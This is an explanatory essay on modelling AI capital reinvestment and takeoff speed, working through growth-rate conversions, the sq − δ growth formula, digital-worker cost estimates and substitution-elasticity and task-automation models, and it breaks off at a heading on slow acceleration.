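# AI capital accumulation and takeoff speed: how to model reinvestment and check it against real growth

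## What counts as a rapid takeoff, and which growth rate to measure

AI capital is the hardware that AI systems run on or act through: chips, data centres, their power supply, and robots. Its owners can sell the systems' work and spend the proceeds on more hardware, which lets the systems do more work. If each round of spending brings in enough income to pay for a larger round, the stock of AI capital compounds. Takeoff is the period in which AI's effects on the economy go from modest to transformative. In principle, reinvestment alone could produce a takeoff, without a sudden leap in the intelligence of any single system.

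How fast the reinvestment loop could run depends on several growth rates. It is easy to quote the wrong one, because a company's sales, its spending on chips, the world's computing power and the world's output can all grow at very different rates in the same year.

### The loop and its parts

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a loop in which more capable AI raises output, higher output finances more computing hardware, and more hardware makes AI more capable. Ordinary machines have never caused runaway growth of this kind, and the usual explanation is that they need workers, whose numbers are limited. Davidson (2021) illustrates this with laptops in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*. The first billion top-quality laptops raise world output if they go to the workers who would gain most from them. After ten billion, another billion adds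 little because there aren't enough people to use them. If factories could also produce AI systems able to do anything a person does with a laptop, there would be no shortage of users, and another billion laptops would raise output again.

A few terms from economics make this precise. Capital is the stock of long-lived things that people use to produce other things. A production function is a formula that gives output for any quantity of inputs, usually capital $K$ and labour $L$. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, start from the extreme case in which machines can replace workers entirely:

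$$Y = AK + BL$$

Here $Y$ is output, $A$ is what a unit of capital produces in a year and $B$ is what a worker produces. When the output consists of machines, $A$ is the number of new machines that one machine can build in a year. Statisticians also use production functions to divide past growth among its sources. The US statistical agency BEA (2026) splits growth from 1997 to 2024 into contributions from labour, capital and productivity (the part that extra inputs do not explain), and reports that capital accounts for the largest share over the long term.

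Savings are the part of income that people do not consume. Depreciation is the part of the capital stock that wears out or becomes obsolete each year. The capital stock grows only by the savings left after replacing what has depreciated. In today's economy, not much is left. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, puts consumption at about four-fifths of US output and notes that most of the rest replaces worn-out capital. There is little point in building more factories than the available workers can staff.

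### Thresholds for speed

The world economy has grown by about 3% a year since 1900, which doubles it every 20 to 30 years. Davidson calls growth explosive when gross world product, the value of all the goods and services the world produces in a year, grows ten times as fast, at 30% a year or more. He points out that electrifying Britain and the United States took from 1880 to 1950, and would have taken seven years at ten times the speed. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* uses the same threshold.

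Rapid takeoff is a stricter standard, requiring output to double in about a year or less. An economy growing at 30% a year needs more than two and a half years to double, so its growth can be explosive in Davidson's sense and still fall well short of a rapid takeoff.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a different kind of test in 2018, based on the order of events. He calls takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles, and fast if the one-year doubling comes without an earlier four-year doubling. Likewise, in a slow takeoff, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year one. The word "slow" is misleading, because a four-year doubling already means average growth of 19% a year, and the one-year doubling still follows. A takeoff can therefore be slow by Christiano's test and rapid by the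 doubling-time standard.

Davidson's later *Takeoff speeds report* turns the test into a ratio between successive doubling times. If output doubles in 24 years, then in 8, then in 2, then in 1, the ratios are 3, 4 and 2. Davidson calls ratios of 4 or more fast and ratios of 2 or less slow. His best guess was a couple of ratios of 3 or 4, settling to slightly under 2, though he gave more than a 20% chance to a ratio above 8. In his table of historical estimates, doubling times fell from 223 years in the period ending in 1820 to 83 years by 1870 and 33 by 1913. Those ratios are roughly 2.5, and every ratio since has been below 2. The only plausible ratio above 4 he mentions dates from around the agricultural revolution, for which the data are very poor.

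None of this measures how quickly the AI systems themselves improve. Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* defined takeoff as the passage from human-level to superhuman AI. AI Impacts, a research group, lists his categories as slow (decades or centuries), moderate (months or years) and fast (minutes to days). Capability can advance faster or slower than its economic effects. Regulation could hold back the use of very capable systems for decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) raises another concern for anyone watching economic data, that the acceleration could happen inside AI laboratories before much deployment. Davidson accepts a version of this and warns that economic signs may appear only long after dangerous capabilities do. Output is therefore a poor warning sign, but it is the natural measure for studying reinvestment, because reinvestment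 depends on income, and a laboratory with a very capable system but no sales can buy more chips only with outside funding.

### Converting between growth rates

Writers on takeoff give growth as an annual percentage, a doubling time or a continuous rate, and the continuous rate causes most of the confusion. A quantity growing at continuous rate $g$ multiplies by $e^g$ each year and doubles in about $0.69/g$ years (0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2).

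*The AI Industrial Explosion* calculates that a fully automated economy with American production methods could grow at a continuous rate of 0.56 a year if it reinvested everything. Since $e^{0.56}$ is 1.75, output would grow by 75% in a year, and it would double in 1.2 years (0.69 divided by 0.56). Misreading 0.56 as 56% annual growth would give a doubling time of nearly 1.6 years. The continuous rate and the annual rate are almost equal at ordinary speeds, where 3% a year is a continuous rate of 0.0296, but the gap widens quickly as growth rises.

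The unit of time matters as well. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a model of agreements to restrain AI development, sets the growth rate of installed computing power at $\ln 2/6$, or about 0.116, per month. At that rate, computing power doubles every six months and quadruples in a year, although 0.116 looks small beside 0.56.

| Case | Growth in one year | Continuous rate per year | Doubling time |
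|---|---|---|---|
| World output since 1900 | 3% | 0.03 | 23 years |
| Four-year doubling in Christiano's test | 19% | 0.17 | 4 years |
| Explosive growth | 30% | 0.26 | 2.6 years |
| Automated economy in *The AI Industrial Explosion* | 75% | 0.56 | 1.2 years |
| One-year doubling | 100% | 0.69 | 1 year |
| Tripling every year | 200% | 1.10 | 7.6 months |
| Computing power in *Agreements Have a Clock* | 300% | 1.39 | 6 months |

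### Constant and rising rates

Every row of that table assumes a constant growth rate. Growth is then exponential, and each doubling takes the same amount of time. If the rate rises, growth is faster than exponential and the doublings get shorter, as in the sequence of 24, 8, 2 and 1 years. In Trammell and Korinek's setup, the type of growth depends on $A$, the number of machines a machine can build. If $A$ is fixed, reinvestment gives exponential growth, which may be very fast. If technical progress keeps raising $A$, the machines might double in number one year and triple the next.

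A rising growth rate in the data does not prove that anything of this kind is going on, though. *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, a post on the forum LessWrong, has a simple example in which AI output adds directly to human output and triples every year. Suppose human output stays at 100:

| Year | AI output | Human output | Total | Growth of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 100 | 101.2 | |
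| 1 | 3.7 | 100 | 103.7 | 2% |
| 2 | 11.1 | 100 | 111.1 | 7% |
| 3 | 33.3 | 100 | 133.3 | 20% |
| 4 | 100 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 5 | 300 | 100 | 400 | 100% |

The AI part grows at a constant rate, but the total's growth rate climbs from 2% to 100% in five years because the AI part makes up more and more of the whole. The total's growth rate would keep climbing towards 200% and then level off, whereas growth that is strictly faster than exponential has no such ceiling.

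The example is also very close to Christiano's dividing line between slow and fast takeoff. Total output very nearly doubles between year 0 and year 4, and a little ordinary growth in human output would complete the doubling, so the four-year doubling comes just before the one-year doubling. If AI output grew by much more than a factor of three each year, takeoff would count as fast. These results depend on the large assumption that AI output needs no human contribution.

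### Four rates that are easy to confuse

In year 1 of the table, the AI sector's output triples, but nothing unusual is visible in the economy as a whole. Real figures are easier to confuse because people use "AI growth" to mean at least four different quantities.

The most visible growth rate is that of a single firm's revenue. An AI company might triple its sales from \$20 billion to \$60 billion in a year, in a world economy of \$100 trillion. Even if the extra \$40 billion were all a net addition to world output, it would raise output by 0.04%, compared with 3% growth in an ordinary year. The true contribution would be smaller, because some of the money pays for electricity and other supplies that already count as someone else's output, and some comes from customers who have stopped buying something else. Starting from \$20 billion, sales would have to triple every year for about five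 years to reach \$4.9 trillion. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* treats AI's economic impact as "significant" when it adds about \$5 trillion a year to world output.

Chip prices also respond differently to one firm's growth than to growth across the whole economy. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* lets output stand for either GDP or one firm's revenue. When it stands for revenue, growth lets the firm afford more chips without much effect on their price, which is reasonable for one buyer among many. If every buyer tries to triple its purchases at once, either the chip factories expand or the price goes up.

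Spending on hardware can grow much faster than the stock of hardware it pays for. Suppose a company owns \$100 billion of equipment, loses a fifth of it to depreciation each year, and spends \$30 billion on new equipment. It ends the year with \$110 billion. The next year it doubles its spending to \$60 billion, loses \$22 billion to depreciation and ends with \$148 billion. The stock grew by 35% in a year when spending rose by 100%. Research Affiliates' *When Will AI Be Both Powerful and Profitable?* (2026) gives five years as a realistic life for AI equipment, compared with the 40 to 45 years over which steel mills and railway tracks depreciated, and concludes that much of what looks like accumulation is replacement.

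The physical stock of computing power is a separate measure, counted in calculations per second. When chips get cheaper, the same money buys more computing power, so it can grow faster than the dollars invested in it. Output may not rise in proportion to computing power, either. *Agreements Have a Clock* assumes that computing power quadruples in a year while the capacity to do AI research only doubles. Some loss of this kind is plausible wherever extra chips bring diminishing returns.

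The definition of explosive growth and Christiano's test both use world output, which includes haircuts and houses as well as software, each weighted by its price. A shortage of physical capital can hold world output back however much cognitive work AI does. In the growth model behind the *Takeoff speeds report*, an unlimited supply of cognitive labour raises output only about fourfold if machines and technology stay as they are. Binder calculates how fast an automated economy's physical output could double but deliberately does not convert the answer into GDP, because goods that machines make in rapidly growing quantities would become extremely cheap and so count for less. The rate of 0.56 likewise describes the physical expansion of an economy already concentrated on heavy industry, and is not a forecast of GDP growth in the year after AI becomes able to do every job.

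### Where growth in AI work comes from

The amount of useful work that AI systems do can rise because their owners buy more hardware, because each dollar buys better hardware, or because better software gets more out of the same machines. Davidson's 2021 account of the loop included all three: AI systems that produce ideas could design better computers, find more efficient ways of running AI on them, and create wealth to spend on building more. These effects multiply, so doubling hardware spending, hardware performance per dollar, and software efficiency gives eight times the work.

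Recent estimates let us roughly split growth in US AI output among extra spending, cheaper hardware and better software. According to Feedbagel's *Measuring the AI Economy*, a news aggregator's summary of a research paper, spending on AI computing grew by over 140% a year in 2024 and 2025, raw computing capacity by over 200%, and AI output adjusted for quality by over 2,000%. These are yearly multiples of about 2.4, 3 and 21. The multiple for capacity is about 1.25 times the multiple for spending, roughly because of cheaper hardware, and the multiple for quality-adjusted output is 7 times the multiple for capacity, roughly because of better software. Measured in continuous rates, software accounts for nearly two-thirds of the growth in quality-adjusted output, extra spending for a little under a third, and cheaper hardware for the small remainder.

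The split is only as accurate as its inputs, each of which is a lower bound. The adjustment for quality rests partly on the falling prices that AI companies charge for a given level of performance, which could reflect thinner profit margins as well as better software. The spending figure also needs care. Buying more hardware is the only one of the three that uses up income, and the purchases belong to the reinvestment loop only when AI systems earned the money. Chips that a company buys with investors' funds or advertising profits add just as much computing power, but they don't show whether the loop can pay for itself.

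## Calculating the growth of capital that reinvests its income

Whether AI capital can pay for its own expansion depends on how much each dollar of it earns, what share of those earnings its owners reinvest in hardware, and how fast the old hardware wears out. A short formula turns these numbers into a growth rate. The hard part is estimating the earnings per dollar, and a common mistake is to take that figure from a single very profitable machine.

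### The formula

Suppose a company owns AI capital worth $K$ dollars. Each dollar of capital brings in $q$ dollars a year after electricity and other running costs, so the company's yearly income is $qK$. It spends a share $s$ of that income on new hardware. Meanwhile it loses a share $\delta$ of the stock to depreciation. Over the year the stock changes by

$$\Delta K = sqK - \delta K$$

and dividing by $K$ gives the growth rate:

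$$g = sq - \delta$$

Here $s$ is the reinvestment rate and $q$ is capital productivity. If $q$ stays constant, income grows at the same rate as the stock.

The economists Roy Harrod and Evsey Domar, working separately in 1939 and 1946, used a formula of this kind to relate a country's growth to its savings. A constant $q$ suits an economy in which machines can do all the work, but it poorly describes an ordinary economy, where the number of workers is limited. Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating production would by itself raise the growth rate dramatically, whereas automating research alone might not.

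*Catch-up growth after AI* (Latham-Proença, 2026) derives the same formula for a fully automated economy. The note accompanies a calculator from the grant-maker Coefficient Giving that estimates what poorer countries lose if AI reaches them late. In the model, production requires a list of tasks, and machines take over more of the tasks as machines get cheaper. While people still do some of the tasks, a shortage of human labour limits how much extra machines can add to output. Once machines do everything, output is proportional to the stock of machines and grows at $sq - \delta$. Latham-Proença interprets $1/q$ as the capital-output ratio, so $q = 0.5$ means that a dollar of yearly output takes two dollars of machines.

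### A running example

Suppose $q = 0.5$ and depreciation is 20% a year, which roughly matches the five-year life that Research Affiliates gives AI equipment. A company with \$100 million of hardware earns \$50 million in a year and spends all of it on more hardware. It also loses \$20 million to depreciation, so it ends the year with \$130 million of hardware. That is 30% growth, just enough to count as explosive if a whole economy grew that fast.

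The first \$20 million of spending only replaces what has worn out, so the company has to reinvest 40% of its income ($\delta/q = 0.2/0.5$) to keep its capital constant. If it reinvests half, its capital grows by 5%. With $q = 1$, reinvesting half gives 30% growth.

| Capital productivity ($q$) | Depreciation | Reinvestment rate | Growth in one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20% | 40% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 50% | 5% |
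| 0.5 | 20% | 100% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 100% | 40% |
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 0% |
| 1 | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| 1 | 20% | 100% | 80% |

Growth is reinvested income minus depreciation, so a modest error in either can change it a lot. With full reinvestment and 20% depreciation, growth falls from 30% to 20% if $q$ is 0.4 instead of 0.5. Doubling in a single year under the same conditions is hard because it takes $q = 1.2$, which means that capital has to earn more than its own price in that year.

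The example compounds growth once a year, in line with a company's annual accounts. If the company instead bought hardware continuously as income arrived, 0.30 would be a continuous rate and the stock would grow by 35% in a year.

A value of 0.5 for $q$ is in the range of existing industry. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) divides the value that US manufacturing produced in 2022 by its physical capital and gets about 0.48. Employees produce part of that value, though, and Forethought very roughly estimates that labour is half the cost of producing physical capital. An automated factory would have to replace those employees cheaply to keep the same ratio. Forethought expects that running factories day and night would more than make up for the cost of replacing them.

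The same growth rate can also come from very different values of $q$, investment and depreciation. Latham-Proença's central case is 18% a year, which he takes from the simulations of full automation in Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024). In those simulations $q$ is 0.5, depreciation is 10%, and households choose to invest 56% of output, so growth is $0.56 \times 0.5 - 0.10 = 0.18$. Latham-Proença points out that an economy investing only 25%, with 5% depreciation, would need $q = 0.92$ to grow as fast. With 56% investment and $q = 0.5$, growth would be only 8% if a fifth of the capital wore out each year, as in the running example.

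He says that the 18% is a benchmark taken from elsewhere and that he has no credible estimate of $q$ for a stock that includes robots, data centres, power systems, factories, mines and the machinery to reproduce all of them. His calculator therefore also shows results for 10% and 30%.

### A growing stock of digital workers

One way to get at $q$ is to ask what it would cost to build a substitute for a worker. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, do this with deliberately plain assumptions: no new technology beyond the AI itself, and no fall in hardware prices. Output is

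$$Y = A L^{0.7} K^{0.3}$$

where $L$ is the number of workers, human or digital, $K$ is all other capital, and $A$ is a constant. The exponents add up to one, so doubling both $L$ and $K$ exactly doubles output. Economists call this constant returns to scale. It rules out growth that keeps accelerating for ever, which many other models of AI and growth allow.

In an ordinary growth model $L$ depends on population. Here the economy can buy more of it:

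$$\frac{dL}{dt} = \frac{s f Y}{c} - \delta_L L \qquad\qquad \frac{dK}{dt} = s(1-f)Y - \delta_K K$$

In these equations, $s$ is the savings rate of the whole economy, $f$ is the share of investment that goes into digital workers, and $c$ is the cost of building one. Each kind of capital has its own depreciation rate.

Long-run growth is fastest when $f$ equals 0.7, the exponent on labour. The economy then holds 70% of its wealth as digital workers and 30% as everything else. Output is proportional to total wealth as long as that mix stays the same, and the two equations reduce to $g = sq - \delta$, with

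$$q \approx 1262 \times c^{-0.7}$$

and $\delta$ an average of the two depreciation rates, weighted 70 to 30. The constant comes from US figures for 2019, when about 180 million workers and \$70 trillion of capital produced \$20 trillion of output.

For the cost of a digital worker, Erdil and Besiroglu rely on Joseph Carlsmith's best guess that the human brain does the equivalent of $10^{15}$ calculations a second. They put the hardware for this at \$15,000, which makes $q$ about 1.5. If depreciation is small enough to ignore, growth reaches 0.30 a year when

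$$c \leq s^{10/7} \times 150{,}000$$

At \$15,000 a worker, a savings rate of 20% is just enough.

Ignoring depreciation is hard to defend for chips. Erdil and Besiroglu's own cost estimate assumes that a chip lasts three years, which means losing about a third of the stock each year. In a footnote, they claim that even with depreciation near 30% a year, a savings rate of 40% still gives explosive growth. On their numbers this is right, but with no margin, since $0.4 \times 1.5 - 0.3 = 0.30$. The 20% savings rate that was enough without depreciation would only replace equipment as it wore out.

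They also test what happens if investment takes time to turn into working capital. When the average delay is $1/\eta$ years, growth without depreciation falls from $sq$ to

$$g = \frac{\eta}{2}\left(\sqrt{1 + \frac{4sq}{\eta}} - 1\right)$$

An average delay of one year would lower a growth rate of 0.30 to 0.24. This loss is tolerable, but the proportional loss grows as $sq$ rises.

Erdil and Besiroglu also raise an objection to their own argument, about who would consume the output. When a human population doubles, there are twice as many people to consume what it makes. If digital workers don't consume anything, extra output has to become higher consumption per person, and people may value additional amounts of the same goods less. They reply that raising everyone in a typical country to the living standard of its richest residents would multiply output many times over without any new technology.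 They still expect explosive growth to be much harder if AI doesn't speed up research, and say they do not strongly endorse the calculation's conclusions.

### How much depends on the cost of a digital worker

The savings claim is very sensitive to the cost $c$. Doubling $c$ from \$15,000 to \$30,000 lowers $q$ from 1.5 to 0.93. With 40% savings and 30% depreciation, this reduces the growth rate from 0.30 to 0.07.

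The \$15,000 estimate seems to be the cost of *a year's* digital labour, whereas $c$ in the equations is the cost of a machine that supplies labour year after year, so $c$ may well be \$30,000 or more. Erdil and Besiroglu start from Nvidia's H100 chip, which they price at \$30,000 plus \$30,000 of energy over three years, running at 40% of its peak speed. On those figures, $10^{15}$ calculations a second take about five-eighths of a chip, which costs about \$19,000, or \$37,500 with the energy. Spread over three years, the \$37,500 comes to \$12,500 a year, which is close to the \$15,000 estimate.

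Ignoring working hours causes an error of similar size in the other direction. A computer can run for all 8,760 hours of the year, while a person works about 2,000. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* adjusts for this, using the same guess about the brain, and estimates that \$425,000 of data-centre capital could replace 130 workers, or about \$3,300 per worker.

| Cost of one digital worker | Basis | $q$ | Continuous growth rate at 40% savings, 30% depreciation | Savings rate needed for 0.30 |
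|---|---|---|---|---|
| \$3,300 | Server running all hours | 4.3 | 1.44 | 14% |
| \$15,000 | Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate | 1.5 | 0.30 | 40% |
| \$37,500 | Chip and energy over three years | 0.79 | 0.02 | 76% |
| \$150,000 | Brain needs ten times the computing | 0.30 | −0.18 | 200% |

The last row uses $10^{16}$ calculations a second, from the higher end of Carlsmith's estimates. Erdil and Besiroglu concede that explosive growth looks unlikely at that cost with the hardware prices of the time. None of the rows includes robot bodies, which physical work would also need, and all of them assume that a surge in demand would not change chip prices. But hardware has been getting cheaper for decades, which would move the economy toward the lower-cost rows. With inputs this uncertain, the claim about 40% savings holds for some reasonable costs and fails badly for others.

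The top row also shows a weakness in the production function. With 70% of wealth in digital workers costing \$15,000 each, the economy has only about \$6,400 of buildings and equipment per worker. The 2019 figures give about \$390,000 per American worker, sixty times as much. If digital workers cost \$3,300 each, the amount falls to \$1,400. The model assumes that output holds up reasonably well with so little buildings and equipment per worker, which is far outside the range that the US data can support. This assumption is a large part of why the model gives such high values of $q$ when computing is cheap.

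### Why a machine's payback time is not the economy's doubling time

The mistake is easier to see with one robot. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* assumes that a mass-produced humanoid robot costs \$30,000. A robot working nearly around the clock at \$30 an hour would earn about \$260,000 a year and pay for itself in six weeks.

Each dollar spent on the robot earns \$8.67 a year. If we put this figure straight into the formula and assume full reinvestment, the robots would seem to multiply at a continuous rate of 8.67 a year, doubling every 29 days. After a year there would be several thousand robots for every one at the start. Depreciation of 20% would make almost no difference to the growth rate.

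Yet *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* estimates that the economy would double in roughly nine to fourteen months, and Binder pairs the same six-week payback with an economy that doubles about once a year. These figures are compatible because a robot costs \$30,000 only when other people already own everything needed to build it and put it to work. If the number of robots doubled every month, the steelworks, mines, robot factories and power stations would have to double every month too, and the robots' earnings would have to pay for them.

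Suppose each robot needs \$490,000 of other capital, such as a workshop and a share of the power grid, to do its \$260,000 of work, and that the \$260,000 is everything the robot and this capital produce together. Including the robot, the total investment is then \$520,000, so $q$ is 0.5. With 20% depreciation and full reinvestment, the growth rate is 30% a year, as in the running example, even though the robot by itself still appears to pay for itself in six weeks. The \$490,000 is invented for illustration, but it isn't far from the \$390,000 of capital per American worker.

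Forethought works through a similar case, in which a \$100,000 robot earns \$240,000 a year and so pays for itself in five months, but calls a five-month doubling time "too simplistic". The price of a robot today includes only a small charge for the factory that made it, because the manufacturer spreads the factory's cost over many years. If the manufacturer normally spreads that cost over ten years but the stock of robots has to double in one, the price of each robot must include ten times the usual charge. Building factories faster also costs more. A new factory takes one to two years to build, and doubling the robots in five months would mean building factories in weeks. Forethought thinks these problems mostly go away at a doubling time of about two years. It then shortens its estimate to about a year or less, because AI would also take over the human planning and design work that goes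 into a robot's price.

Even with unlimited money, delays in investment would greatly slow growth. In Erdil and Besiroglu's formula for delayed investment, an average delay of one year cuts the robot's growth rate from 8.67 to about 2.5 per year, so doubling would take more than three months instead of one.

The other half of the problem is that the \$260,000 comes from a human wage, which is high because human labour is scarce. The first robots could earn nearly that much, but each additional robot adds to the supply of labour and pushes its price down. In Erdil and Besiroglu's production function, one more worker adds about \$78,000 a year to the US economy of 2019, so a \$15,000 digital worker would pay for itself in ten weeks. By the time the economy has reached its long-run mix of workers and other capital, one more adds about \$23,000 a year and takes eight months to pay for itself.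 Wages follow a similar pattern in Korinek and Suh's main simulation, rising slightly at first and then collapsing until they equal the return on capital, before the steady 18% growth begins. If every kind of capital earned 50 cents on the dollar, as in the running example, a \$30,000 robot would bring in \$15,000 a year, or \$1.71 an hour.

The price of robots determines the payback time but has little effect on growth. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* also considers the extreme case of free labour. Robots would then pay for themselves instantly, and the payback method would give an infinite growth rate. The paper's calculated rate is only slightly higher than with \$30,000 robots, because factories and infrastructure still have to produce more of themselves. If robots and computing cost ten times as much, the economy still doubles in just over two years with factories running at today's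 US rate.

A short payback time does show how strongly investors will want more robots. For a while the number of robots could grow much faster than the economy, since there are few of them at the start and manufacturers can convert existing factories to make them. Power generation is already a large industry, and there is no comparable set of factories to convert to expand it. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, energy production could not double within the first two years after full automation, even with full reinvestment, because today's economy makes too little of the equipment needed.

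## Deciding whether machines replace workers or only assist them

The formula $g = sq - \delta$ gives lasting growth only if $q$ holds steady, and it usually doesn't when the number of workers is fixed. In Davidson's laptop example, each extra laptop adds little to output once there aren't enough people to use them all.

If $q$ starts at 0.5, the savings rate is 25% and depreciation is 5%, capital grows by 7.5% in the first year. As capital grows and the number of workers stays the same, $q$ falls. Growth stops once $q$ reaches 0.2, because savings then only replace worn-out capital. How far $q$ falls depends on how well machines can do the work that people do now. Economists who make different assumptions about this can predict growth rates that differ by a factor of ten, even if they agree about savings and depreciation.

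### The elasticity of substitution

The elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, is a number for how easily capital can take the place of labour. If wages rise by 1% relative to the cost of using capital, firms raise the amount of capital per worker by $\sigma$ per cent. A constant-elasticity (CES) production function keeps $\sigma$ the same however much capital there is:

$$Y = \left[aK^{\rho} + (1-a)L^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho} \qquad\qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma - 1}{\sigma}$$

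Here $a$ is the weight on capital. Let capital, labour and output all start at 1, with $a = 0.4$ and a workforce that never grows. With an elasticity of 0.5, $\rho$ is −1 and the function becomes

$$Y = \frac{1}{0.4/K + 0.6}$$

Extra capital shrinks the first term in the denominator but leaves the 0.6 alone. Output can approach 1/0.6, or 1.67, and can never rise by more than 67%, however much capital there is. With an elasticity of 2, $\rho$ is 0.5 and

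$$Y = \left(0.4\sqrt{K} + 0.6\right)^2$$

Output now has no ceiling, but it still grows more slowly than capital. Output per unit of capital falls towards $0.4^2$, or 16% of its starting value. If $q$ starts at 0.5, the two cases look like this:

| Capital | Output, elasticity 0.5 | $q$, elasticity 0.5 | Output, elasticity 2 | $q$, elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 0.31 | 1.36 | 0.34 |
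| 10 | 1.56 | 0.08 | 3.48 | 0.17 |
| 100 | 1.66 | 0.01 | 21.2 | 0.11 |
| Unlimited | 1.67 | 0 | Unlimited | 0.08 |

With 25% savings and 5% depreciation, growth eventually stops in both cases. At an elasticity of 0.5, capital levels off at 3.5 times its original level and output at 1.4 times. At an elasticity of 2, capital reaches 6.7 times its original level and output 2.7 times. If $q$ did fall to 0.08, saving 25% of income would add only 2% to the capital stock each year, less than the 5% lost to depreciation. The economy would have to save more than 62.5% of its income to keep growing forever. If capital wore out at 20% a year, as AI hardware may, growth would stop even if the economy saved all its income.

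Easy substitution isn't enough for lasting growth here, because machines must also produce enough without human help. The starting $q$ of 0.5 includes everything that workers helped to produce, and capital's own contribution was only 40% of that. Even if machines could replace workers perfectly, $q$ would fall to 0.2, and savings of 25% would exactly cover depreciation, leaving nothing to add to the capital stock.

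An elasticity of exactly one lies between the two cases because output has no ceiling but $q$ falls towards zero. Erdil and Besiroglu's production function has this elasticity, and they got explosive growth from it because investment in their model could go to digital workers as well as other capital.

### Automating one task at a time

AI changes what machines can do, so an elasticity fixed by past technology describes it poorly. Task models, like the one behind Latham-Proença's calculator, instead follow which tasks machines can perform. The economist Joseph Zeira published an early model of this kind in 1998. In the simple version given by Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, people do every task until someone finds a way to automate it, after which a unit of capital does what a unit of labour did before. If the elasticity between tasks is one,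 output is

$$Y = AK^{\alpha}L^{1-\alpha}$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of tasks that machines do, weighted by importance, and also capital's share of income. Suppose better technology raises $A$ by $g$ a year. Output per worker rises by $g$ directly, and some of the extra output becomes new capital, which raises output again. In the long run capital grows as fast as output, so the growth of output per worker equals $g$ plus $\alpha$ times itself, and

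$$\text{growth} = \frac{g}{1-\alpha}$$

With $g$ at 1.2% a year, growth is 2% when capital's share is 40%, 4% when it is 70%, and 24% when it is 95%. At 100% the formula breaks down, because machines can then produce more machines without labour.

The trouble with Zeira's model is that automation has been going on since the industrial revolution, yet growth rates and capital's share of income were fairly stable over the twentieth century. Aghion and colleagues account for this by setting the elasticity between tasks below one. If machines do a fraction $\beta$ of the tasks, with capital and labour spread evenly over their own tasks, output becomes

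$$Y = A\left[\beta\left(\frac{K}{\beta}\right)^{\rho} + (1-\beta)\left(\frac{L}{1-\beta}\right)^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}$$

Automation has two opposing effects on capital's share of income. It raises the share because machines do more of the tasks. But it also makes machine-made goods cheaper, and people don't buy enough extra to make up for the lower prices, so spending shifts towards whatever still needs labour. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, and it helps to explain why farming shrank as a share of the economy as it became much more productive.

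Automation also lets people concentrate on fewer tasks. When machines take over half of the remaining human tasks, there are twice as many workers for each of the rest. If machines take over a constant fraction $\theta$ of the remaining tasks each year, and nothing else improves, output per worker eventually grows at a rate of $\theta/(1-\sigma)$. With an elasticity $\sigma$ of 0.5, automating 1% of the remaining tasks a year gives growth of 2%, close to the historical US rate. Automating 10% a year would give 20%, if the economy saved enough for capital to keep up. Growth can therefore be very fast while people still do some of the work, but only as long as automation stays fast.

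When machines take over the last task, the labour term disappears, $q$ stops falling, and growth returns to $sq - \delta$. If people permanently do even 1% of tasks and don't become more productive at them, output eventually reaches a ceiling.

### How long partial automation can sustain growth

The ceiling may be a long way off. Korinek and Suh show in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* that an economy can behave for a while as if machines could do everything. This happens when machines become able to do new tasks faster than the economy can build them. People are then still doing many tasks that machines could do, so an extra machine is as useful as an extra worker. Trammell and Korinek give a condition that amounts to

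$$\frac{K}{b} < \frac{L}{1-b}$$

where $b$ is the fraction of tasks that machines are able to do, and one unit of capital does as much as one worker.

If machines can do 90% of tasks, the condition holds until there are nine machines per worker. An economy that starts with one machine per worker could therefore double its capital about three times, raising output fivefold. If machines can do 99% of tasks, the condition holds until there are 99 machines per worker, which allows between six and seven doublings and a fiftyfold rise in output. At one doubling a year, either case would be a rapid takeoff lasting several years, with people still doing some essential work at the end. After that, human labour becomes the scarce input again and $q$ starts to fall. In one of Korinek and Suh's simulations, a burst of automation makes wages collapse, and they recover once capital has caught up.

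The high returns on scarce computing power fall as the stock grows, just as each additional robot lowers the price of robot work. Korinek and Suh expect computing power to eventually earn the same return as other capital, although the adjustment could take a long time. Today's profits on AI chips could therefore be well above the long-run value of $q$.

### Conditions for fast growth from production alone

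Trammell and Korinek's conclusion that automating production would by itself sharply raise growth depends mainly on the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour rising above one. Most estimates now put it at one or below. Trammell and Korinek argue that it will probably rise at some point even without a sudden advance in AI, because rising wages make it profitable to use machines that were once too expensive.

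The savings rate also can't be negligible, and machines can't be very unproductive. Ordinary-looking numbers can fail this test, as in the case with an elasticity of 2. But once labour no longer limits output, firms have a strong incentive to make machines more productive, which would raise the level at which $q$ settles. Trammell and Korinek also show that people would not cut their saving fast enough to stop the acceleration, unless they became ever less willing to postpone consumption as they grew richer.

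Land and minerals could also eventually stop growth, however good the machines are, if production requires them and other inputs are poor substitutes. Trammell and Korinek think such a hard limit is unlikely to matter soon, since natural resources earn less than 5% of income. In their milder case, resources earn a constant 5%. Automation then raises capital's share from 33% to 95%, which multiplies long-run growth by about 13 under the formula $g/(1-\alpha)$. But a small share today is weak evidence about an economy that doubles every year, because a scarce input's share of income rises as everything else becomes plentiful.

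Capital can grow quickly if machines can build more machines, even if other work still needs people. Suppose machines make machines without help, while consumer goods still need workers, with an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour of one and a weight of 0.4 on capital. If the capital stock grows at a continuous rate of 0.30 a year, consumption grows at 0.12. If the elasticity in consumer goods is below one, labour eventually limits consumption even as the number of machines keeps compounding.

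### The case for slow acceleration

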